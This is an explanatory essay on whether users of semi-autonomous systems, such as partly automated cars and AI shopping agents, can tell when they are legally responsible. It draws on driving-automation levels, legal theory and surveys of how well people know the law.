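# Can users tell when they remain responsible for a semi-autonomous AI system's actions?

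## What it takes for a user to know they are responsible

A semi-autonomous system does part of a task by itself while a person keeps some duty to supervise it, approve its actions or take over from it. The most familiar example is a car that steers and brakes for part of a journey, and a newer one is an AI agent that buys, writes and sends things on a person's behalf. The user is responsible for only some of what happens, and what they are responsible for can change while the system is running. A user who is mistaken about this may stop watching at the wrong moment or keep watching unnecessarily.

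Suppose a driver on a motorway switches on a feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. After twenty uneventful minutes, the driver starts reading a message on a phone. Traffic ahead stops, and the car brakes too late and hits a van.

Suppose a person tells an AI agent to reorder printer ink and lets it pay with a stored card. The agent buys cartridges for a different printer model from a shop that doesn't accept returns.

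### Four meanings of responsibility

Each case has several answers to who is responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

A person or thing is causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes, even if it was not the main one. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The driver's glance at the phone and the car's late braking both pass this test, as do the shopper's brief instruction and the agent's choice of cartridge, so causation alone does little to separate the user's responsibility from the system's.

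Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, including the duty to supervise. The motorway driver has a duty to watch the road even when nothing has gone wrong. The shopper's duty is harder to state. It might be to check the basket before paying, to read the receipt afterwards, or only to pay.

Legal liability concerns harm that has already happened. A criminal conviction usually requires both prohibited conduct and a mental element such as intention, recklessness or knowledge, though some regulatory offences do not require the mental element. A negligence claim requires that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. The driver could face both prosecution and a claim from the van's owner. The shopper has probably committed no crime, and the dispute over who pays for the ink is largely a matter of contract.

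Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that they fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. A shopper who had no chance to see the basket may still owe the money without deserving blame.

In real cases, too, someone can be responsible in one of the four senses but not in another. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues describe the safety driver as negligent, but they also point to well-documented engineering failures. Only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable; prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. The car could not have been a defendant, since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Either a human or a company is liable for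 what such a system does, or whoever suffered the loss bears it.

In the narrow sense that matters most here, a person is legally responsible for an outcome if the law can punish them or make them pay for it. The responsibility boundary separates what the user is responsible for in this sense from what the maker, the operator or nobody is responsible for.

### Levels of driving automation

For the motorway driver, the boundary of responsibility depends on which kind of feature was on. Engineers sort these features into six levels using SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of vehicle engineers. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a short guide from the US road safety agency, describes the same levels in plain language.

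| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives and watches the road |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Stays available to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, and reaches a safe stop without help | Rides as a passenger |
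| 5 | Does all the driving on any road | Rides as a passenger |

Features up to Level 2 assist a human driver, who remains fully responsible. From Level 3 upwards, self-driving features do all the driving in set conditions without needing anyone to watch. The large legal change therefore comes between Levels 2 and 3, but the two can feel much alike from the driver's seat because the car holds its lane and speed in both. The driver in the example had a Level 2 feature and was still the driver. NHTSA tells consumers that every vehicle now on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times.

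Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the system can no longer handle the driving. A Level 3 system issues a request to intervene, and the human must respond. If the human does not, some cars will stop in their lane and turn on the hazard lights, but the standard treats this as damage limitation, not part of the system's assigned job. A Level 4 system has to reach safety by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts from Waymo's cars as its example of Level 4.

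The standard assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car. SAE International gives the example of a single vehicle that offers Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, one after another, as well as ordinary driving. The question "What level is my car?" therefore has no single answer. The standard also defines a person's role by the design of the feature, whatever the person is doing. A driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person who must take over.

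SAE International describes its standard as "descriptive and informative rather than normative", so a level does not by itself decide who pays for a crash. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, proposes that the human has full responsibility at Levels 1 and 2, shared responsibility at Level 3, where the human has become the system's assistant, and no responsibility for the driving at Levels 4 and 5. Fernández Llorca calls Level 3 "rather confusing" and sees it as a perhaps necessary but undesirable step toward higher levels. This is an engineer's proposal, and legislators can assign responsibility differently.

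### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is AI software that pursues a goal through several steps and acts in other systems, for example by buying, sending or changing files. While an ordinary chatbot might suggest which ink to buy, an agent finds a shop, fills the basket and pays. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares existing definitions, which share some traits but also differ. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, distinguishes agents, which do things for their users, from standard generative AI, which answers queries and produces text or images.

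The same regulators have their own scale, which the law firm Ashurst summarises as running from "tool" through "assistant" and "operator" to "collaborator" and "autonomous actor", with the last two still largely theoretical. The scale helps regulators sort products, but it is less useful to shoppers, because a shopper can't learn from the word "operator" whether to check the basket. In April 2026 the forum warned that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

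### Four kinds of boundary

Some responsibility boundaries are fixed, so the same person is responsible whatever the system is doing. British businesses that use AI agents face such a boundary. The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, writes in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), "If an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible".

Responsibility can also change with the mode. As the transport minister Lightwood (2025) told Parliament, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats the person in the driving seat as the driver while a self-driving feature is off. While the feature is on, that person becomes a "user-in-charge" who is not responsible for how the car drives.

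With AI agents, the limit of a user's responsibility often depends on the authority the user gave. Suppose a shopper allowed purchases of up to £50 from one named shop, and the agent spent £80 somewhere else. That shopper has a far better case for refusing the bill than someone who told the agent to buy whatever looked best, partly because payment law treats authorised and unauthorised payments differently. Users can move this limit by widening a permission, and they may have done so months earlier with a single click.

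Responsibility can also be shared. Porter and colleagues observe that a person may bear only part of the fault for a harm. If a Level 3 system issues a late request to intervene, and the user then responds late, a court might divide the loss between the user and the manufacturer. The user can't know the proportions in advance, only that part of the loss may be theirs.

These kinds of responsibility can occur together. When a Level 3 feature comes on, responsibility for the driving shifts away from the human, who must still respond to requests to take over. If the handover goes badly, the loss may be divided.

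### Three conditions for guidance

A rule about responsibility can guide people's behavior beforehand and determine who bears a loss afterward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), laws set requirements for citizens and also instruct officials what to do when citizens fail to comply. Even a secret law could instruct officials. Similarly, an insurer can read a car's data log after a crash and establish whether the human or the system was driving, even if the human had no idea at the time. The rule then determines who bears the loss, although it didn't guide anyone's behavior before the crash.

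A rule must meet further conditions to guide what people do. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that people can live by rules only if the rules are, among other things, public, clear, stable and possible to follow. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, apply this point to criminal codes, arguing that a law requiring people to help a stranger in danger can influence a potential rescuer only if the rescuer knows about it. Courts do not accept ignorance of the law as an excuse. Defenders of that principle argue that it gives citizens a reason to learn the law, but citizens may still not learn it.

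One condition is rule knowledge, which means that users of a semi-autonomous system know how the law or the contract assigns responsibility in different situations. For example, a motorway driver needs to know that they remain responsible while using lane-keeping and distance control, and a shopper needs to know who pays when an agent with permission to buy picks the wrong thing.

Users also need mode awareness, which means knowing which state the system is in now and so which rule applies. A person could know the rules for Level 2 and Level 3 perfectly and still believe that the Level 3 feature is on when the car has just returned to Level 2. Similarly, an agent's user needs to know which permissions are active, or whether the agent is drafting an email or sending one. Users don't need mode awareness when the boundary of responsibility is fixed. A boundary that switches is not an unstable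 law in Fuller's sense, because the rule itself may stay the same for decades while the system's state changes several times in an hour.

Users also need the time and ability to act. Porter and colleagues argue that a duty is appropriate only if its holder can fulfil it in practice, and they call instantaneous human takeover of an autonomous vehicle unrealistic. Similarly, if an agent completes a purchase in two seconds without showing the basket, the shopper may know exactly who will have to pay but have no time to intervene.

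A boundary is legible if ordinary users can tell when they are responsible and when they are not. A measure of legibility has to test both. A driver who always assumes responsibility will be right in a Level 2 car but wrong whenever a Level 3 feature is on. This mistake is safe, but the driver loses the free time the feature offers, and a survey covering only moments when the driver is responsible would miss it. Believing that the system is responsible when the human is would be the dangerous mistake. Legibility depends on both rule knowledge and mode awareness. It does not guarantee that users can act in time, since a driver may correctly recognize their responsibility only half a second before a collision.

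### The pessimistic argument

With these terms, the case against relying on users' liability to make them careful runs as follows.

1. Liability makes users careful only if they roughly know, when they act, what they answer for.
2. People know even fixed rules poorly.
3. A shifting or partial boundary demands more knowledge than a fixed one, and demands it afresh at each shift.
4. So, without help, shifting and partial boundaries will not guide users' behaviour.

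The link between liability and knowledge in the opening premise is partly a point of legal theory, but researchers can also test it by studying whether behaviour changes when the law changes and whether people act on mistaken beliefs about the law. Much depends on what "roughly" means in that premise, because a crude belief such as "the driver always gets the blame" might be enough to keep a driver's eyes on the road, even though it would be false in a car with a Level 3 feature.

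Surveys that compare people's beliefs about the law with the law itself are relevant to the claim that people know fixed rules poorly, even if the surveys don't involve machines. If people misjudge work or housing rules that have not changed in years, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a rule whose application changes during a journey.

Several kinds of research help show what else users must understand when the boundaries of their responsibility are shifting or partial. Experiments test whether people find it easier to follow a rule that depends on an easily observed fact than a vague standard such as "take reasonable care". Driving studies measure whether people know which mode a car is in and how long they need to take over. For AI agents, the evidence comes from surveys of users, experiments with them, and the contract terms they accept. Research on how people divide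 blame between a human and a machine is also relevant, because users who do not know the rule may rely on their sense of who deserves the blame, which may not match the law.

The conclusion depends on the words "without help". Trials of displays, feature names, warnings and approval steps show how much designers can help users, and legislators can also help by choosing simpler rules. The conclusion is also all-or-nothing, while the evidence is about proportions of users. If 70 per cent of users place a boundary correctly, the boundary guides many of them, but a great many people on the road are still wrong about whether they are driving.

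## What people know about the laws that apply to them

The pessimistic argument assumes that people know even fixed rules poorly. Researchers have tested this with rules on dismissal from work, self-defence and marijuana.

Benjamin van Rooij's *Do People Know the Law?* (2021) reviewed research on people's knowledge of the law in employment, family affairs, criminal justice, education and health care. It found ignorance and misunderstanding common across these fields, though some groups knew some laws better than other groups did. According to Global Relay's *What behavioral science teaches us about compliance*, even school administrators and doctors have large gaps in their knowledge of the law that governs their own work. For doctors, these gaps include the rules on medical liability, which determine when they themselves have to pay.

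### Testing beliefs against the law

In nearly every US state, private employment is "at will" by default. An employer may dismiss a worker for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, unless a contract or a specific legal exception forbids it. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended the rule partly by arguing that both sides understand it, since the phrase has "the convenient virtue of meaning just what it says".

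In *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, Kim (1997) tested whether workers understand the at-will rule. In 1996 Kim's team approached 398 people who were filing unemployment claims in and around St Louis, Missouri, and 337 completed a written survey. The survey described eight dismissals, said that none involved a contract or unlawful discrimination, and asked whether a court would find each one lawful. Two, for poor performance and for lack of work, would be lawful under almost any system, and most people got them right. Answers to the other six show whether someone understands the at-will rule.

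| Reason for dismissal | Missouri law | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| To hire someone cheaper | Lawful | 82% |
| Reporting a colleague's theft to a supervisor | Lawful | 79% |
| Mistaken belief that the worker stole money | Lawful | 87% |
| Personal dislike | Lawful | 89% |
| Reporting fire-safety violations to a government agency | Unlawful | 9% |
| Refusing to take part in illegal billing | Unlawful | 10% |

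Someone who answered "unlawful" every time would get two of the six questions right, and 63% of respondents had exactly that score. Fewer than 10% got more than half right. If Kim had asked only about the fire-safety and billing cases, these workers would have looked very well informed. Scores rose a little with education, from an average of 35% among people without a high school diploma to 50% among people with some graduate education.

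The respondents all came from one metropolitan area, and most had just lost a job. Kim points out that losing a job might have taught them the rule, or that better-informed workers might have avoided losing theirs, so the respondents could have known either more or less than workers in general. Kim then collected data in New York and California for *Norms, learning, and law* (1999). The three states recognise quite different exceptions to the at-will rule, but workers' answers followed remarkably similar patterns.

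Comparing states in this way separates knowledge of the law from lucky guesses. For *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson chose four states that each had a criminal rule most other states lacked. They surveyed 203 state university employees, who had lived in their home states for 28 years on average. All the respondents read the same four stories and gave first the punishment they personally thought right, then the punishment they believed their state would impose.

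| Conduct in the story | States with the unusual rule | Expected punishment there | Expected punishment in the other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving an injured stranger without calling for help | Wisconsin: a crime | 36% | 39% |
| Killing an attacker instead of safely driving away | North Dakota and Wisconsin: a crime | 79% | 71% |
| Not reporting a known felon | South Dakota: a crime | 80% | 76% |
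| Killing a fleeing burglar to recover property | Texas: not a crime | 49% | 77% |

Eighty per cent of the South Dakotans were right about their duty to report a felon. But 76% of people elsewhere gave the same answer, which was wrong where they lived, so the South Dakotans' accuracy probably had little to do with their state's law. Texas was the only state where residents' beliefs were clearly closer than other people's to the actual rule.

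The sample was small, and only 29% of the people contacted took part. University employees are better educated than average, which should, if anything, have made them better informed. Darley and colleagues calculated that they had an 85% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of state law on beliefs, but they could have missed a small one.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Respondents' answers about the law in these surveys tended to follow their own views of what it should be. Darley and colleagues used a path analysis, a statistical model of which factors predict which others, to find out what the answers were based on. In the story of the injured stranger, the punishment that people thought right strongly predicted the punishment they attributed to the state, with a coefficient of 0.60 (0 means no relationship). The state's actual law did not predict their answers. The coefficients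 for people's own views were 0.49 for the duty to retreat, 0.52 for killing the burglar and 0.25 for failing to report the felon.

The researchers' explanation is that people consult their own moral opinion and assume that the state shares it. Psychologists have long known that people overestimate how many others, legislators included, agree with them. *Do Citizens Accurately Perceive Marijuana Sanction Risks?* (MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues, 2008) describes an older survey that fits this explanation. Among 2,400 Arizona adults, beliefs about the penalties for nineteen crimes were somewhat related to the real maximum penalties, but more closely related to the penalties respondents thought appropriate.

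When people don't know the law, they may assume it matches custom, just as they may assume it matches their moral opinions. Kim argues that common employment practices lead workers to expect that nobody will lose a job without cause, and that workers mistake this expectation for a legal right. People's beliefs can also reflect older law. In another study that MacCoun and colleagues cite, people's intuitions about criminal attempts matched the traditional common law better than the newer code in force in their state.

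This explains why the errors lean one way. If people guessed when they didn't know a rule, their errors would fall on both sides and roughly cancel out. Kim's respondents averaged 51% correct across all eight questions, which looks like guessing, but on most individual questions between 79% and 92% of them gave the same answer. People who share a norm will give the same answer, which is right only where the law agrees with the norm.

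It is harder to predict which norm people will use. Fairness, the usual answer, does not fit all the evidence. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, studied non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a competitor after they leave. Employees tended to believe that even clearly unenforceable clauses were enforceable, including those in their own contracts. So workers overestimate their protection against dismissal and underestimate their freedom to leave for a competitor. Wishful thinking can't explain both mistakes. Neither can a simple belief that the law forbids whatever is unfair to workers, since many workers would presumably think it unfair to be kept out of their trade.

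The non-compete mistake more likely comes from the norm that people should keep their promises. According to *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, most nonlawyers think that agreeing to a contract binds them to all its terms, even unfair or unenforceable ones. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, in *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, found that ordinary people understand contract formation almost entirely in terms of formalities, whereas under modern doctrine it depends on whether the parties actually assented. *The Error Theory of Contract* (2018) lists the idea that a contract must be signed and in writing as a common false belief.

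When an AI agent buys the wrong printer ink, these norms can lead the shopper to opposite conclusions, either of which could be legally wrong. The shopper may feel they don't have to pay because they never agreed to that purchase, or that they do because they once clicked "accept" on the agent's terms.

Written notices do not easily change such beliefs. Kim asked the St Louis workers about the same cost-cutting dismissal again, this time adding statements that the employer had made. One statement, in a personnel manual, reserved the right to dismiss staff "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". Of the 277 people who had thought the dismissal unlawful, 74% still thought so. Promises of job security had more effect, although Missouri courts would not have enforced the two that Kim tested. Among the 60 people who had correctly called the dismissal lawful, 45% changed their minds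 when the employer had offered "permanent employment", and 58% did so when the manual promised dismissal only for just cause.

The 60 were a small group, and they may have differed from the 277 in other ways. Respondents could also reasonably have supposed that the law overrides a company's manual. The result is therefore evidence that a disclaimer in a company's terms may do little to settle what users believe about responsibility, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn a rule when someone explains it to them.

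Mistaken beliefs also change what people do. Prescott and Starr conclude that employees who believe an unenforceable non-compete is binding probably pass up better jobs because of it.

### Rules that protect people only in part

Self-defence is a close precedent for the partial responsibility of someone using a semi-autonomous system, because the law protects a person who kills an attacker only on certain conditions. Of the four states that Darley and colleagues studied, North Dakota and Wisconsin required the person to retreat first if they could, and the other two did not.

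In the story they used, two cars full of rowdy teenagers block the way of a driver named Robert. As he turns to leave, one of the teenagers stabs him through the open window, wounding him slightly, and then approaches again with the knife raised. Robert knows he can safely drive away, but he takes out a gun and kills the attacker.

In the two states with a duty to retreat, 79% of respondents expected the state to punish Robert, compared with 71% in the two states without one. The average predicted sentence was about three years in the states with the duty and one year in the others, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Respondents' own views hardly differed between the two groups, and residents of the states that required retreat were, if anything, slightly more forgiving. Better-educated residents of those states predicted lighter sentences than other residents did, so their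 predictions were further from the law.

Most people seem to have assumed the same rule, roughly "you may kill only if you have to", whether or not their state imposed it. They were right in North Dakota and Wisconsin, but in Texas and South Dakota the law protected them more than they thought, and someone with that belief might give up a defence the law allowed. A driver who keeps watching the road while a Level 3 feature is driving makes the same kind of mistake, with far less at stake.

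Workers made the opposite mistake about dismissal. Missouri law protected at-will employees from being fired for refusing to break the law, but not from being fired because they were disliked. Most of Kim's respondents called any dismissal without a good reason unlawful, so they were right about the first case and wrong about the second. Users of semi-autonomous systems could likewise apply one rule to cases that the law treats differently, and be right about some of them without knowing that the law makes a distinction.

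Legal questions about self-defence and dismissal have yes-or-no answers, such as whether Robert is guilty. Partial responsibility calls for a different kind of knowledge, because a court can divide a loss and make someone bear, for example, 30% of it. This is probably harder to learn than the conditions of a defence, since everyday norms don't include percentages.

### How a change in the law becomes known

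The history of US marijuana law is more encouraging, at least at first. About a dozen states "decriminalised" possession in the 1970s, which was commonly understood to mean that someone caught with a small amount would face a civil penalty instead of possible jail time. This protection was also partial, since selling marijuana and smoking it in public remained crimes.

MacCoun and colleagues reproduce survey results on what high school seniors believed about the law in their own state. In states that changed their laws between April 1976 and July 1977, the share who thought possession could lead to jail fell from 58% in 1976 to 18% in 1980. In states that made no change, it fell only from 39% to 35%. The first two figures come from only 135 and 91 students, but a forty-point drop is too large to attribute to chance. Within four years, most of these teenagers had learned of the new rule, or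 at least stopped believing that the old one applied.

By the early 2000s, the difference between what people in decriminalised states and people elsewhere believed about the penalty for marijuana possession had almost vanished. MacCoun and colleagues analysed a national survey from 2001 to 2003, in which 135,388 adults were asked for their state's maximum penalty for a first offence of possessing an ounce or less. In the 2001 data, 31% of people in decriminalised states named jail, against 33% elsewhere. Nearly a third in both kinds of state said they did not know. Six per cent believed that jail was mandatory, which was not true in any state.

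The label "decriminalised" could have been part of the problem. By 2001, five of the twelve states known for having decriminalised marijuana still classed possession as a crime, while seven states without that reputation had removed its criminal status. The researchers therefore regrouped the states by whether the law itself had removed jail or a criminal record. The answers still differed little, with 31% naming jail where the law had made either change and 33% elsewhere.

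They suggest that people learn about a law from the publicity when it changes, and that this knowledge then fades. They counted 22 opinion essays on drug legalisation in the *New York Times* in the 1970s, all of which mentioned marijuana, and 37 in the 1990s, of which 15 did. Some fading was already visible among the high school seniors in the states that had changed their laws earliest, where the share answering "I just don't know" rose from 21% in 1976 to 32% in 1980. The comparison between the two surveys is rough, because one covered high school seniors in the 1970s and the other covered adults of all ages in the 2000s, but both patterns fit this explanation.

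People may never learn of a law that gets no publicity. Darley and colleagues searched newspapers published in Wisconsin's capital from 1980 to 1990 for coverage of the state's duty to assist, which the legislature enacted in 1983. They found no articles about the law and no reports of anyone on trial for breaking it. The researchers remark that Wisconsin residents who wrongly thought they had no such duty were in a sense right about what would happen to them if they failed to help.

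Public knowledge of a new law on self-driving cars could be good by this standard in the law's first years, when it is in the news. Someone who buys such a car second-hand a decade later would be in the same position as the adults in the 2001 survey. Publicity can also teach only the rule. That was enough for marijuana users in the 1970s, who had to learn about a single change in the law, but a driver with a Level 3 feature must also notice every time the car passes from one legal state to the other.

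### Whether law can work without being known

People's poor knowledge of the law matters less if liability can still influence them. The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that it cannot.

Some evidence suggests that laws affect behaviour more when people know about them. *Correct knowledge of medical cannabis legal status in one's own state* (2019) compared how well American adolescents and adults knew their state's law between 2004 and 2013, when only some states allowed patients to use cannabis. Adolescents knew less than adults, and earlier research had found that medical cannabis laws affected use only among adults. The study doesn't show whether knowledge of the law or cannabis use came first, since people who use cannabis have a reason to look up the law.

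MacCoun and colleagues think that studies find small and inconsistent effects of decriminalisation on marijuana use partly because people know little about the laws. But they also note that the timing doesn't fit this explanation. Early studies mostly found no effect in years when people clearly knew which states had changed their laws, and some later studies found an effect in years when people could barely tell which states had. Either some of these studies are mistaken or a law can affect behaviour without ordinary people knowing about it.

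Social norms are one such path. People know that murder is a crime without reading a statute. In *Homo Juridicus* (2020), van Rooij argues that people respond to others rather than deciding individually whether to comply with the law. If so, a rule needs only to match what others already do for people to follow it. Texas may be an example. Darley and colleagues found that Texans were more lenient than other people toward killing a burglar, and that the difference in beliefs about state law disappeared after accounting for these attitudes. They suspect that Texan attitudes produced the law rather than the reverse, but their data can't confirm this.

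Norms could likewise tell people using driver assistance that they are responsible, if they feel that whoever sits behind the wheel answers for the car. But that feeling can't tell them when responsibility shifts. AI agents are too new to have settled customs, so users may fall back on intuitions about blaming machines.

Liability can also work through better-informed parties such as insurers, employers and manufacturers. Economists make a similar argument about markets, where not every buyer has to understand the terms as long as enough do to make sellers compete on them. Kim finds little support for this argument among the St Louis workers, because most scores clustered around two right answers out of six. Informed workers might have pushed employers toward better terms for everyone if the workers had been split between a large well-informed group and a large ignorant one.

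The informed party also needs a reason to share what it knows. If staff wrongly believe that a non-compete clause binds them, their employer keeps people who would otherwise leave and gains nothing by correcting them. Prescott and Starr find evidence for both supply-side and demand-side explanations of why these beliefs persist. Even organisations willing to pass a rule on may misstate it. C-LAB, van Rooij's research group in Amsterdam, is studying how legal rules pass from enforcement agencies through organisations to the individuals meant to follow them.

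Unlike an employer, a car manufacturer can build the rule into the product. If a Level 2 system monitors the driver's eyes and switches itself off when the driver looks away from the road for too long, the driver will behave roughly as the law requires, even without knowing the law. This can also work for a new rule or a shifting boundary, since the manufacturer's lawyers can read the statute and its engineers can make the car respond to each change of mode. The premise is therefore too strong, because careful use does not always require the user to know the law.

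It requires someone else to be careful on the user's behalf, and if the user alone is liable, the manufacturer has only an indirect reason to be. Insurers can do less than manufacturers. A higher premium may discourage someone from buying a car with a certain feature, but premiums are billed once a year, so they can't help a driver know which mode the car is in at a given moment.

Users might also learn from experience. Epstein wrote that a worker who had made a bad bargain "probably will not make the same mistake a second time". The results on marijuana give this some support. MacCoun and colleagues estimated that living in a decriminalised state multiplied the odds of naming a fine or probation instead of jail by 1.3 among adults in general and by 1.7 among people who had used marijuana in the past year. Older studies that they review also found that people who had broken the law without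 being punished judged the risk of punishment more accurately than the law-abiding public did.

People do not always learn a law through experience with it. Kim found that workers who had been fired understood the rule on dismissal no better than others did, and the same was true of those who had been responsible for hiring and firing. Years in the workforce made no significant difference. In the study by Darley and colleagues, long residence in a state did not help either. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reports that people in one study knew no more about the laws they considered important than about others.

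A likely reason for the contrast is that marijuana users have a practical use for the information and friends who share it, while fired workers who never consult a lawyer learn only that they have lost the job. People learn a legal rule from experience when the legal result follows the act soon and visibly. This seldom happens for drivers, because crashes are rare and an insurer or court may take months to decide who pays. Drivers learn from uneventful journeys that the system is reliable, but not who is responsible when it fails.

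Shoppers who use AI agents are better placed to learn from experience. Their losses are often small, mistakes may be frequent, and the shop or card company will usually tell them within weeks whether it will refund a mistaken purchase. What they learn will apply only until the provider changes its terms or the shoppers give the agent more permissions.

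## Clear rules, vague standards and their effect on behaviour

Making the law clearer may not be enough to ensure that people know it. The at-will rule on dismissal is short, simple and well settled, yet most of the workers Kim surveyed got it wrong. People use "clear" for several different properties of a rule, and how far clarity can help depends partly on which one is meant.

### Four kinds of clarity

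A rule has plain wording if an ordinary reader can understand its sentences. It has few conditions if the reader needs only one or two facts to apply it. It has an observable trigger if, when users have to act, they can see the fact their responsibility depends on. It has a predictable result if anyone who knows the facts can tell in advance what a court would decide.

Suppose the provider of a shopping agent adopts the rule "You pay for an order if its fraud score was above 80." The rule is plainly worded and has one condition, so anyone who has the score knows who pays. But shoppers can't see the score. A shopper could therefore understand the rule and still not know, when approving an order, whether they would have to pay for it.

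The provider might instead write "You pay if you did not take reasonable care." This is just as plain and has only one condition. Shoppers can observe their own conduct, but they can't predict whether a court would consider a ten-second look at the basket reasonable. "You pay if you pressed 'approve'" is clear in all four ways. It is a bright-line rule, meaning one that depends on an easily observed fact.

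Plain wording and few conditions mainly help users know the rules. Whether users know which mode the system is in depends on the trigger, and rewriting the terms of use can't make a hidden trigger visible.

### Plainer and shorter texts

Contracts are hard to read largely because of how lawyers write them. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) analysed about 10 million words and found that rare jargon, passive constructions, odd capitalisation and "center-embedded" clauses are far more common in contracts than in other kinds of writing. A center-embedded clause interrupts a sentence before its main thought is complete. MIT News' *Objection* reproduces an example about severance pay, in which a 22-word definition separates "any payment or benefit by the Company" from its verb.

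The researchers gave nonlawyers either the legal text or a version with the same meaning but without some of these features. Moving the definitions into separate sentences helped readers most. Replacing words like "lessee" with common ones like "tenant" also helped, but removing the passive voice and the capitals made no difference.

According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*, nonlawyers could typically recall about 38% of a legal document and between 45% and 50% of a plain version. On the same task, more than 100 lawyers recalled about 45% of the legalese and just over half of the plain text. Plain wording therefore let nonlawyers recall roughly as much as lawyers recalled from legalese, but they still failed to recall about half the content. A second group of lawyers judged the plain contracts equally enforceable, which suggests that companies could rewrite their terms at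 little legal risk.

Laypeople also write this way. In experiments with 286 people, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, in *Even laypeople use legalese*, found that participants wrote more convoluted sentences when asked to write an official law. Their explanation, which they call the "magic spell hypothesis", is that people use strange language to give a text authority, as in a spell.

These recall tests measured how well people remembered a text they had just read for an experiment, but employees and customers usually have other things to do and may need the rule weeks later. In *Is Less More?*, Oded, de Bruijn and colleagues tested shorter texts under more realistic conditions, with 1,235 employees of an international technology company. They randomly assigned employees to receive a 19-page anti-bribery policy in standard legal language, a two-page version, a one-page illustrated overview of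 the essential rules, or no policy. All the employees then answered questions about the rules and about what they thought was normal in the company, and played a game in which they could gain real money through bribery.

None of the three formats improved knowledge of the rules or reduced corrupt behaviour compared with having no policy, and the formats did not differ from one another. The employees' beliefs and choices followed what they considered the norm. Radical Compliance's *Study*, a trade report on the experiment, adds that the company was about to introduce its first anti-corruption policy, so the control group had not learned the rules from an older one. The company had, however, published a new code of conduct a few months earlier.

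Length may still matter despite this result. Employees may have skimmed all three documents or already known most of the right answers from common sense, and in either case shortening the text would have made little difference. But the illustrated page was about as short as a company's terms can realistically be. If employees learned nothing measurable from it minutes after receiving it, a user is unlikely to learn much from a page of terms they accepted when they installed an AI agent.

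### Settling the details before or after people act

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards mainly by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, but a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because the driver learns only in court which speed was unreasonable.

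Rules usually cost more to make than standards, because somebody has to study the problem in advance, but standards cost more to use, because each person has to guess what they require and each court has to work it out afresh. A rule is therefore better value when the same situation arises often. If a regulator spends £1 million working out how carefully people should check an agent's small purchases, and shoppers make 100 million of them, the research costs a penny per purchase. No shopper would pay a lawyer to find out what "reasonable care" requires when an agent buys a printer cartridge. For a rare and peculiar accident, it is cheaper to let a court decide if the case comes up.

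Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content a court will supply later. This depends on people actually looking up the rule. Large companies employ staff to do so, but individuals often don't look, so the advantage of rules is less certain for consumers.

A law can be complex even when its content is settled early. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats precision and timing as separate characteristics. A tax code can contain thousands of details, all fixed in advance, and a court can apply a standard by looking at one or two facts. Legislators who prefer rules for semi-autonomous systems could therefore end up with a long table of modes, road types and exceptions that no driver can remember. A short rule avoids this but fits individual cases less well, so it will hold some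 careful people liable and excuse some careless ones.

### Guessing what a court will require

A person who can't tell what the law requires might become careless, because they may get away with it, or extremely careful, to be on the safe side. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) models both reactions.

A user can check an AI agent's order before it goes through. Each check takes £2 worth of time and prevents less loss than the one before.

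| Checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from a wrong order | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £20 | £20 |
| 1 | £2 | £10 | £12 |
| 2 | £4 | £6 | £10 |
| 3 | £6 | £5 | £11 |

Two checks give the lowest total. A third costs £2 and prevents only £1 of loss.

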